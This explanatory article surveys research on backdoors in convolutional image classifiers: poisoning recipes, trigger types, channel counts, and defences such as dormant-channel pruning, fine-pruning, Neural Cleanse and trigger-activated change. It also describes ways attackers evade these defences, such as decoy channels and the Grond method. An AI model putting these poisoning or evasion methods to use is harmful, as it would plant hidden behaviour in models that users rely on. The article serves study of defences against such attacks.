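# How few units carry a backdoor in convolutional image classifiers

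## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what counts as a unit that carries it?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a particular mark or distortion (the trigger) appears in a picture, it outputs a label that an attacker chose in advance (the target class). The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is malicious code that opens a system to anyone who knows the password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and the system identified anyone who wore them as the target person.

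Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, which gives attackers a chance to insert a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classic example, a traffic-sign recogniser that mistook about 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a user who tested it on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the backdoor.

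Something in such a network must detect the sticker and change the answer. If it occupies only a small part of the network, a defender could in principle remove that part and keep the rest. How small the part is depends heavily on what one counts as a part, and researchers in this field use the same name for different things.

### From image to class scores

The networks at issue are convolutional. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function:

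$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b_i$, called biases. The function $\phi$ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. Each filter slides across its input and produces one number, called an activation, at each position. The activation is large where the local pattern matches the filter. The grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map, or channel.

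Much of the evidence on backdoors comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one network, ResNet-18. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes. ResNet-18, introduced by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, starts with a convolution of 64 filters. Four stages of four convolutions each follow, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters per convolution, respectively. A shortcut connection adds the input of each pair of convolutions to the pair's output, channel by channel. Where the number of channels changes, a 1 × 1 convolution on the shortcut can make the input's channel count match the output's.

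At the end the network averages each of the 512 final feature maps into a single number $\bar{a}_k$ and computes a score for each class $c$ from those numbers alone:

$$z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{512} v_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k + b_c$$

The label is the class with the highest score. A trigger can change the label only by changing some of these 512 averages, whatever it does in earlier layers. This is a good reason to look for backdoors in the last convolutional layer, but not a reason to look only there.

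### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor requires no access to the network's internals. The attacker takes a share of the training images (the poisoning rate), pastes a small patch into each, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. The network is then trained as usual. It easily learns to associate the patch with the target class because the two always appear together, while the untouched images preserve its performance on ordinary inputs.

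Gu and colleagues explain that the attacker would ideally add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. The user has fixed the architecture, however, so the detector has to fit into weights that are already doing something else. The number of channels it takes up depends on the solution training finds rather than on anyone's design.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) give a typical CIFAR-10 example in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They used a 3 × 3 patch, a poisoning rate of 10% and class 0 as the target. The resulting ResNet-18 correctly labelled 93.86% of trigger-free test images (its clean accuracy) and assigned 100% of triggered images to the target class (its attack success rate, or ASR). The ASR was also 100% at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%.

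Zheng and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR) without images that truly belong to the target class, since a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, define it as the fraction of triggered test images classified as the target and mention no such exclusion. The difference matters most when the ASR is low. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, a network with no backdoor would score about 10% if the target class is included and under 1% if it is excluded.

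Clean accuracy must also be reported with the ASR because a network so damaged that it gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that label is the attacker's target. Zheng and colleagues saw the ASR for some attacks return to 100% in this way when they pruned nearly every channel.

### Targets and triggers

The patch example is an all-to-one attack, in which every triggered image receives the same label. In an all-to-all attack the label depends on the true class, usually by moving it up one place, so that a triggered image of class 3 is labelled class 4. Gu and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and got the shifted label on more than 99% of triggered images. The network still has to recognise the object in an all-to-all attack, whereas an all-to-one backdoor can ignore it. Clean accuracy should therefore be a rough ceiling on the ASR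 of an all-to-all attack. Zheng and colleagues report figures consistent with this, with an ASR of 93.89% and clean accuracy of 94.60%.

There are several types of trigger. The oldest is the fixed patch, and researchers often call that attack "BadNets". For a blended trigger, the attacker faintly mixes a second image, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into the whole picture. With pattern triggers, Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% by adding around 50 poisoned images to a training set of some 600,000.

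*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as the trigger, shifting the image's existing pixels slightly along a smooth, fixed field of displacements without adding anything to the picture. Human testers misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, clean and warped together, compared with 7.4% for patches. On CIFAR-10 the attack reached an ASR of 99.55%. Unlike simpler attacks, WaNet also trains on some images that carry a different, random warp and keep their correct label, so that the network learns to react to the chosen warp and ignore others.

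In an input-dependent attack, the trigger differs from image to image, so a defender has no single pattern to reconstruct. Some papers call the best-known version IAD, others IAB, and occasionally "Dynamic". Quantization triggers, as in the Bpp attack, slightly coarsen the colour values of the whole image.

Clean-label attacks differ from other backdoor attacks more in how they poison the training data than in how the trigger looks. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person checking labels finds no errors. The two that come up most are LC (also called CL, CLA or CLB) and Narcissus, which computes its trigger beforehand on a stand-in network. Because the poisoned images all come from one class, a low poisoning rate over the whole training set can cover much of that class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness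 in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a default rate of 5%, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or half of the target class.

### Channels, activations, weights and bits

"Neuron" is the most confusing term because papers use it in two senses. In *BadNets* a neuron is a single position in a feature map, and all the neurons of a channel share one filter. In *Fine-Pruning*, published a year later, pruning a neuron means removing a whole output channel. Xu and colleagues also use "neuron" to mean a channel. The last convolutional layer of a CIFAR ResNet-18 has 512 neurons if a neuron is a channel, but 8,192 if it is a single position, because each feature map is a 4 × 4 grid.

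Each channel is computed by a filter made up of weights, and each weight is usually stored as 32 bits. A filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, because it covers a 3 × 3 window across 512 input channels. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer has only 27, because the input has three colour channels. The common adaptation of ResNet-18 for small images uses first-layer filters of this size (MMPretrain's *ResNet_CIFAR* is one public implementation). Weights and bits matter here because some attackers skip training and edit the stored network directly, changing a few weights or even flipping individual bits in memory. A count of flipped bits is not directly comparable to a count of pruned channels, even when both are small.

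For channels, the denominator follows from the architecture:

| Part of a CIFAR ResNet-18 | Convolutions | Channels in each | Channels in all | Feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 64 | 64 | 32 × 32 |
| Stage 1 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 32 × 32 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 128 | 512 | 16 × 16 |
| Stage 3 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 8 × 8 |
| Stage 4 | 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 4 × 4 |
| Shortcut convolutions | 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 896 | 16 × 16 to 4 × 4 |

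The total is 3,904 channels without the shortcuts and 4,800 with them. The "18" in the name excludes the shortcuts and counts only the other convolutions and the final scoring layer, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) reports 4,810 neurons and 11 million parameters for the network. The neuron count exactly matches all 4,800 channels plus the ten class scores.

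*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports disabling a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by pruning 41 neurons, which in this method are channels. That is 8% of the 512 channels in the last layer, 1.05% of the network's 3,904 convolutional channels excluding shortcut convolutions, or 0.85% of the 4,800 including them. The fair figure is 0.85%, because the method pruned across all the network's blocks; 8% would be right only if every pruned channel were in a single 512-channel layer. The share of weights also depends on which layers the channels are in. Forty-one first-layer filters hold about 1,100 weights and 41 last-layer filters about 189,000, so 41 channels could hold anywhere from 0.01% to 1.7% of the network's parameters.

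The name of an architecture does not reliably indicate how many channels its layers have. The CIFAR-10 networks that He and colleagues designed are much narrower than ResNet-18 and end in layers of 64 channels, so 41 channels would be nearly two thirds of such a layer.

"Removing" a channel can also mean different things. Wu and Wang set a channel's weights to zero but keep its bias, so the channel outputs the same constant for every image. And because shortcuts add other values to a convolution's output, zeroing that output still leaves those values in the resulting feature map.

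### Responding, disabling, sufficient

Even with the unit and the denominator fixed, "how many channels carry the backdoor" can mean at least three things.

It can mean the channels that respond to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues measure this with the trigger-activated change (TAC). They run the same test images through the network with and without the trigger, and average the size of the difference in each channel:

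$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ for image $x$, $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test images. Adding the trigger will change a great many channels at least slightly, so any count of responding channels depends on the chosen TAC cut-off. A channel that changes a lot may also have little effect on the label, since later layers may give it little weight.

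The units that carry a backdoor can be defined as a disabling set, which is a set of channels whose joint removal brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. Pruning experiments test necessity in this sense. The result is interesting only if clean accuracy stays high, because removing every channel would also disable the backdoor.

"The units that carry a backdoor" can also mean a sufficient set. The test for this gives the chosen few channels the values they would have with the trigger present, keeps the other channels at their clean-image values, and checks whether the classifier predicts the target label.

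These three quantities can differ a lot, as a made-up example from the last layer shows. Suppose the trigger has to raise the target's score by more than 10 points relative to the correct class. When the trigger appears, one channel supplies 12 points and twelve others supply 1 point each, so thirteen channels respond. The large channel is sufficient by itself, but removing it does not stop the attack because the other twelve still supply 12 points. The smallest disabling set has three channels, the large one and two small ones. If the large channel were not there to begin with, twelve channels would respond, eleven would be needed to produce the target label, and removing any two would stop the attack. A backdoor can therefore take fewer channels to produce than to remove, or the reverse. Earlier in the network, the contributions pass through further non-linear layers and no longer simply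 add up, so the three quantities can differ even more.

Researchers don't check every combination of channels to find the smallest set whose pruning disables the backdoor. With 4,800 channels there are $2^{4800}$ combinations, and Wu and Wang call the exact problem too difficult to solve in feasible time. They and others instead rank channels by a score or optimise an approximation, then prune. The size of a published disabling set is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, since the method may have missed a smaller set.

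## Does the backdoor sit in channels that clean images leave idle?

Gu and colleagues, who built the stop-sign backdoor, looked for it in the 256 channels of their traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer. They compared the layer's average activations on clean images with those on images with a sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. The other neurons behaved the same way in both cases.

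The network in this comparison was trained to give any stickered sign a random wrong label. The paper gives no count of the neurons in each group, so "three groups" does not tell us how many channels are involved. The comparison shows only a correlation, but amplifying these neurons made the attack more damaging, so they evidently have some influence on the label.

Something similar appeared in the first layer of a smaller network, a handwritten-digit classifier. Gu and colleagues found that some of its 16 first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger, which was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. They found no such first-layer filters in the traffic-sign network. They think this is partly because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, and the network may build up its sticker detector over several layers, as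 it does for ordinary objects. If so, a backdoor could have a few channels of its own late in a network but none early on.

These observations suggest the hypothesis that large networks have spare channels and that training on poisoned images puts the backdoor there. If it is correct, a defender could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, which is normally unknown to them. They could run clean images through the network and delete the channels that stay dormant (near-zero average activation).

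### Pruning the quietest channels first

Liu and colleagues tested this hypothesis in *Fine-Pruning*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Rank the channels from least to most active.
3. Prune them in that order, measuring clean accuracy after each removal.
4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

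Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features more sparsely, so each removal there changes the network's behaviour more. They knew the triggers, so they could plot the attack success rate (ASR), which a defender never sees, alongside clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues reproduced three earlier attacks. The face-recognition attack uses sunglasses as its trigger. To poison the network, which distinguishes 1,283 people, they added sunglasses to the faces of 180 of those people and relabelled the images. The poisoned network reached 97.8% accuracy on clean images and an attack success rate of 100%.

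The speech attack targets a convolutional network that recognises spoken digits. The network isn't an image classifier in the usual sense, but it has the same kind of layers. The attack is all-to-all: a fixed noise pattern in the recording raises the network's answer by one. With 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones, the network reached 99% clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was only 77%.

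The traffic-sign attack is again the one with random wrong labels. Because it has no target class, Liu and colleagues define its ASR differently:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{triggered}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the network's accuracies on images with and without the sticker. Any mistake on a stickered sign counts as a success for the attack, so even a network without a backdoor scores above zero. Gu and colleagues trained such a network, which was 90.0% accurate on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones, giving an "ASR" of about 9%.

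All three networks go through roughly the same phases as pruning proceeds. At first, neither the ASR nor clean accuracy changes, because the first channels pruned are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Then the ASR falls sharply while clean accuracy holds steady, as pruning removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs. Finally, clean accuracy falls too, because only channels necessary for the ordinary task are left.

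The ASR stayed roughly flat at first and collapsed only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. In a layer of 256 channels, as in the speech and traffic-sign networks, that means removing 174 to 210 channels and leaving 46 to 82. When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They call the pruned networks immune, which is fair for the face network but too strong for the other two, even allowing for the easier definition of success in the traffic-sign attack.

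### What the 68% to 82% threshold measures

The ranking puts useless channels first, so the threshold of 68% to 82% mostly reflects how many useless channels the layer has, not how much of the layer these backdoors occupy.

Suppose a layer of 256 channels has 180 that never respond to anything, six that respond only to the trigger, and 70 that do the ordinary classification. Pruning the least active channels first removes the 180, then the six, so the attack stops after 186 removals, or 73% of the layer. Removing only those six would also have stopped it. If the layer had only 100 unresponsive channels, the attack would stop after 106 removals, or 41%, even though the backdoor would still occupy six channels.

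So the 174 to 210 channels are a disabling set, but their number is a very loose upper limit on the size of the smallest one. The number of channels removed while the ASR is falling would be a better guide. If the channels removed earlier also output zero on triggered inputs, they contribute nothing to the attack, and the channels removed during the fall are a disabling set by themselves. Liu and colleagues describe the fall as sharp, which suggests a fairly small number, but they only plot it and don't count the channels.

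The attack's late collapse is also a little odd. If the backdoor channels were completely silent on clean inputs, they would tie with the useless ones, and the ranking would have no basis for removing them later. Two explanations fit the pruning curves. The backdoor channels may be slightly active on clean inputs, which would push them up the ranking. Or they may be scattered among the silent ones but redundant, so that the attack works until nearly all the backdoor channels are pruned.

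Thresholds also differ a lot between experiments. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports that a patch backdoor failed once pruning by clean activation reached 30% of neurons, on both ImageNet (a large collection of photographs of everyday objects) and the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. That is less than half of the lowest threshold in *Fine-Pruning*. The networks may have had fewer idle channels, or the backdoor channels may have ranked lower in clean activation among them, so the lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoors used fewer channels.

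Many researchers still use dormant-channel pruning as a standard defence to test attacks against. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, prunes the least active 20% of channels in each of the later convolutional layers it selects. In the last layer, this is far less than the share that had to be pruned before the backdoors in *Fine-Pruning* failed. An attack that survives such a test could therefore still sit entirely in dormant channels.

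### Backdoors in channels that clean images use

Liu and colleagues also found that a backdoor doesn't have to use idle channels. An attacker who expects this kind of pruning can train the backdoor into the channels that the ordinary task already uses and leave the idle ones in place as decoys. The defender then ranks the decoys first for removal, and removing them doesn't affect the attack.

This attack confined clean and triggered activity to the same 15% of the last layer's channels in the speech network (about 38 of 256) and the same 3% in the traffic-sign network (about 8 of 256). In the face network, about 84% of the layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images. The attacks still worked, with an ASR of 99.8% for faces, 78% for speech and 90% for traffic signs.

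Pruning by clean activation no longer helped much. In the face network, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. Reducing the speech attack's ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. For traffic signs, clean accuracy fell and the ASR stayed high.

These experiments put a much tighter limit on a backdoor's size than the pruning thresholds do. In the traffic-sign network, the backdoor and the ordinary task shared about eight channels in that layer. The task was easy, with three kinds of sign to tell apart, and the attacker had deliberately confined both to a few channels. The result therefore shows that a backdoor can work with that few channels, but not how many it would use without the constraint.

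A backdoor can share a channel with clean images because a ReLU can output any value from zero upwards, so the next layer's output can depend on how strongly the channel responds as well as whether it responds. If a channel is active on clean images, with an average output of 2, but averages 8 on triggered ones, and it feeds directly into the target class's score with a weight of 1.5, the trigger adds 9 points to that score on average.

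A trigger can also work by suppressing a channel. If a channel averages 4 on clean images and adds to the correct class's score with a weight of 2, a trigger that reduces the channel to zero lowers that score by 8 on average. A search for dormant channels would miss this one because it is active on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest both mechanisms but do not establish how much their networks relied on each.

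Backdoors can share channels with clean images even when the attacker doesn't arrange it. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) revisited the sunglasses backdoor and varied ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. In some of the resulting networks, clean faces also activated the backdoor channels, and pruning failed. Dormancy can therefore depend on training settings as well as on the attack, but we can't tell from this study how common such cases are, because Veldanda and Garg were looking for them. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), co-written by all three *Fine-Pruning* researchers, also reports several networks in which clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons. Pruning those neurons caused large losses of clean accuracy that retraining could not recover.

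How badly the defence fails also depends on how much clean accuracy the defender will give up. Both papers applied pruning followed by retraining to apparently the same sunglasses network, since the starting figures match exactly (97.89% clean accuracy and 99.98% ASR). Veldanda and Garg reduced the ASR to 95.97% and lost 0.7 percentage points of clean accuracy. Veldanda and colleagues reduced the ASR to 30.12% but lost 6.5 points. The most likely reason is that they pruned further, although the retraining may also have differed.

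The effect of pruning also depends on the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) reports that on ImageNet, pruning 60% of neurons brought the attack success rate of a blended trigger below 10% but left that of a trigger that varies from image to image above 95%.

### Why fine-tuning should leave dormant channels alone

In the retraining step of these defences, called fine-tuning, the defender trains the finished network a little more on clean images, usually with small steps. Liu and colleagues explain why this may not remove the backdoor, even though nothing in the clean images reinforces it.

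Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes as that weight changes. Write $s_k = w_k x + b_k$ for the weighted sum that channel $k$ computes at one position, where $x$ is the input to its filter, and $a_k = \phi(s_k)$ for the resulting activation. The gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the filter's weights is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\,\phi'(s_k)\,x$$

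added up over all positions and images. The slope $\phi'$ of a ReLU is zero wherever $s_k$ is negative. If $s_k$ is negative at every position of every clean image, the whole gradient is zero and the filter does not change. The weights that carry the channel's output to the next layer don't change either, because their gradients are proportional to $a_k$, which is also zero. The channel and its connection to the target class come through fine-tuning intact, ready for the next triggered image.

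The argument holds only if the channel is exactly silent on clean images. A low average activation is not enough, because a channel that fires weakly on a few clean images has a non-zero gradient on those images. Fine-tuning can also affect a silent channel indirectly, by changing the earlier layers that supply its input.

Pruning and fine-tuning should therefore complement each other. Pruning removes the backdoor channels that fine-tuning cannot touch, and fine-tuning repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Against a backdoor in shared channels, pruning removes only decoys, but fine-tuning can now change the channels that matter, because clean images activate them. Liu and colleagues call the combination fine-pruning, and compared it with fine-tuning alone:

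| Network | Where the backdoor sits | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Wherever training put it | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Wherever training put it | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | Wherever training put it | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Face | Shared channels | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Shared channels | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Shared channels | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

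Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised the accuracy of the traffic-sign networks. It defended against each of these six attacks at least as well as fine-tuning did.

The results support the defence better than they support the explanation. The ordinary traffic-sign backdoor fits the explanation best, since fine-tuning alone barely affected it, while pruning before fine-tuning greatly reduced the ASR. But fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, which should have been impossible if its channels were silent on clean faces. Liu and colleagues use this network to illustrate dormant backdoor channels. Probably either those channels were weakly active on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed earlier layers enough to break the attack.

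The speech results are harder to explain. Fine-tuning left a higher ASR on the shared-channel network (52%) than on the dormant-channel one (43.5%), although it should work better on shared channels. Pruning the shared-channel network before fine-tuning it brought the ASR down to zero. If pruning had removed only decoys, the ASR should have stayed near the 52% left by fine-tuning alone, so pruning may also have removed channels that the backdoor used.

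Later evidence from a standard image classifier also counts against strict dormancy. Wu and Wang fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor on 500 clean images. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01, the ASR fell from 99.97% to 11.70% and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.48%. With a rate of 0.02, they fell to 2.95% and 87.23%. Fine-pruning did better than the 0.01 run on both measures, with an ASR of 5.34% and clean accuracy of 92.18%. Since fine-tuning on clean images alone disrupted most of this backdoor, at least some of the weights it depended on, in the backdoor channels or in the layers around them, must have been active on clean images.

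## How many channels change when the trigger is added?

Dormant-channel pruning uses only channel activations on clean images. A more direct test is to run the same images through the network with and without the trigger and rank the channels by how much their activations differ. Nearly every channel changes at least slightly, but in most backdoored networks examined this way, some channels change far more than the rest. Researchers usually plot these outliers without counting them, so most evidence of how many there are is indirect.

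### Ranking neurons with a reconstructed trigger

A defender normally doesn't have the trigger, so Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reconstruct one first. For each class, they search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class. The patch has a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The search minimises

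$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is the image $x$ with the patch applied, $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the error measured against the candidate class $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the size of the mask. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of clean images. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is probably the target of a backdoor. In a handwritten-digit network, the reconstructed patch had a size of 12 pixels, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and appeared in the same place.

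Wang and colleagues then rank the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer by how much their activations differ between clean and triggered images. In most of their networks this layer is fully connected, so each neuron outputs a single number instead of a feature map.

They found that the attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of neurons and set the rest to zero. In one of their face-recognition networks, the layer has 160 neurons, so 1% is one or two. This is an easier test for the backdoor to pass than leaving the other neurons at their clean-image values, because setting them to zero also removes most of the evidence for the correct class that the remaining neurons would have to outweigh.

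Some of these neurons were also active on clean images. In a traffic-sign network, the top 1% had an average activation of 43 on clean images and 304 on triggered ones. Across six networks, the real trigger multiplied the average activation by 4 to 12.

Removing the backdoor took many more neurons than producing it. The traffic-sign network distinguishes 43 signs, and its trigger, a 4 × 4 white square, had an ASR of 97.4%. Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons with the largest differences first and had to remove about 30% of the layer to bring the ASR close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.06%. They attribute the gap between 1% and 30% to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are gone. The 1% figure also came from an easier test, which probably explains some of the gap.

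The result also depends on which layer is pruned. Removing at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, instead of pruning the second-to-last layer, brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% in all four networks with a patch backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8%. This may be because a few convolutional channels detect the patch and the next layer spreads their signal over many neurons, so blocking the signal earlier requires removing fewer of them. The difference was largest in the face network with 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Pruning that layer until the ASR reached 1.6% reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%.

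A ranking of this kind depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. Wang and colleagues also tested a face-recognition network called Trojan Square, whose attackers designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed patch was less than a tenth the size of the real trigger and in a different part of the image. Pruning 30% of neurons cut the reconstructed patch's attack success rate (ASR) to 10.1%, but the real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

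### Pruning the channels with the highest peaks

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried a simpler criterion on AlexNet, which they trained on the same 43 traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. They summarised the activations of the 128 neurons in its last convolutional layer in three ways: the sum of their absolute values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the highest value. The highest value rose most when they added the trigger.

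They therefore pruned neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, which they gradually lowered from 32.3, the highest activation that any clean image produced. At a threshold of 7, the ASR had fallen from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, the ASR was 42.99% and clean accuracy 91.38%. They don't report how many neurons they pruned, so it is unclear whether the backdoor occupied too many neurons to remove without losing much clean accuracy or whether the threshold missed the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor.

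A later test suggests that the criterion often picks the wrong channels. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 93.86% to 92.12%, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. A channel can have a high peak because it responds strongly to ordinary objects, with or without the trigger.

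### Trigger-activated change, with an example

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much a channel's feature map changes when the trigger is added, averaged over the test images. For each image, the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every position, so increases and decreases count equally. A rise of 1 at all 16 positions of a 4 × 4 feature map counts as 4, the same as a rise of 4 at a single position.

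Suppose a layer has five channels, each with a single output, and the trigger has the same effect on every image:

| Channel | Clean activation | Triggered activation | TAC | Share of total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| D | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 8% |
| E | 7.0 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 7% |

Channel A accounts for 60% of the total change. One channel counts as responding with a cut-off of 5, two with a cut-off of 1.2, and five with a cut-off of 0.5. Pruning every channel with an activation above 7 would remove channel E, which the trigger barely affects, and leave channel A in place.

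Real networks show a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced TAC in *Data-free Backdoor Removal*, plotted it for every layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. Some layers had a few outlying channels with extremely high TAC. Most of these channels also had an unusually high channel Lipschitz bound, which a defender can compute from the weights alone. The paper doesn't say how many outliers there were.

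In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas plotted TAC for 512 channels at the end of ResNet-18 under a range of attacks. The values were much higher than in networks without a backdoor, and some channels stood out. To test whether these channels mattered, they pruned every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold, using several different thresholds. For each of ten attacks, at least one threshold gave a low ASR and high clean accuracy.

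The high-TAC channels in those ten networks therefore included a set whose removal disabled the backdoor and left performance on the ordinary task largely intact. This is stronger evidence than the plots because it comes from removing the channels. But Xu and Koffas needed the real trigger to rank the channels, and they give the thresholds without saying how many channels exceeded them.

The pattern doesn't hold for Grond, an attack introduced in the same paper and designed to spread the backdoor out. After each round of training, Grond finds the channels most sensitive to changes in the input and replaces their weights with the layer's average. Pruning Grond's high-TAC channels also damaged clean accuracy.

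### Why a backdoor channel has two humps

TAC doesn't account for how much a channel varies across clean images. A rise of 2 is easy to see in a channel whose clean values span 0.5, but not in one whose clean values span 20. In their work on pre-activations, Zheng and colleagues instead examined the whole distribution of each channel's values. For each image, they recorded the highest value in the channel's feature map before the ReLU, because the ReLU would distort the distribution.

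In most channels these values roughly follow a bell curve, and adding the trigger hardly moves it. In a typical backdoor channel, clean images form one hump and triggered images form another. The channel has learned to react to the trigger, which shifts its value by a similar amount whatever else is in the picture. If the poisoning rate is $\rho$, the channel's values over the whole training set follow approximately

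$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance on clean images, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance on triggered ones.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can find such channels without knowing which images are poisoned. The method uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

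$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$$

The bell curve has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. So if the defender rescales every channel's values to a variance of 1, two-humped channels will have lower entropy than ordinary ones. For example, suppose 10% of images carry the trigger, each hump has a standard deviation of 1, and the humps are 6 apart. After rescaling, the entropy is about 1.02, compared with 1.42 for a bell curve.

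A defender who has only the finished network and some clean images can use its batch-normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation is a step that rescales each channel during training, and it stores a running mean and variance for later use. If some training images carried the trigger, the stored values describe clean and triggered images together. The defender can compute the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean images and compare them with the stored values $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

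$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

In the same example, the stored mean is 0.6 above the clean mean and the stored variance is 4.24 instead of 1, so $D$ is about 0.38. For a channel that ignores the trigger it is zero. (Real networks store the mean and variance over all positions in the feature map, not just the highest value, so the exact numbers would differ.)

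The signal gets weaker as the poisoning rate falls, even if the channel reacts to the trigger just as strongly. With 1% of images poisoned instead of 10%, the same two humps give a $D$ of only about 0.02. A patch backdoor can still have an ASR of 100% at that rate.

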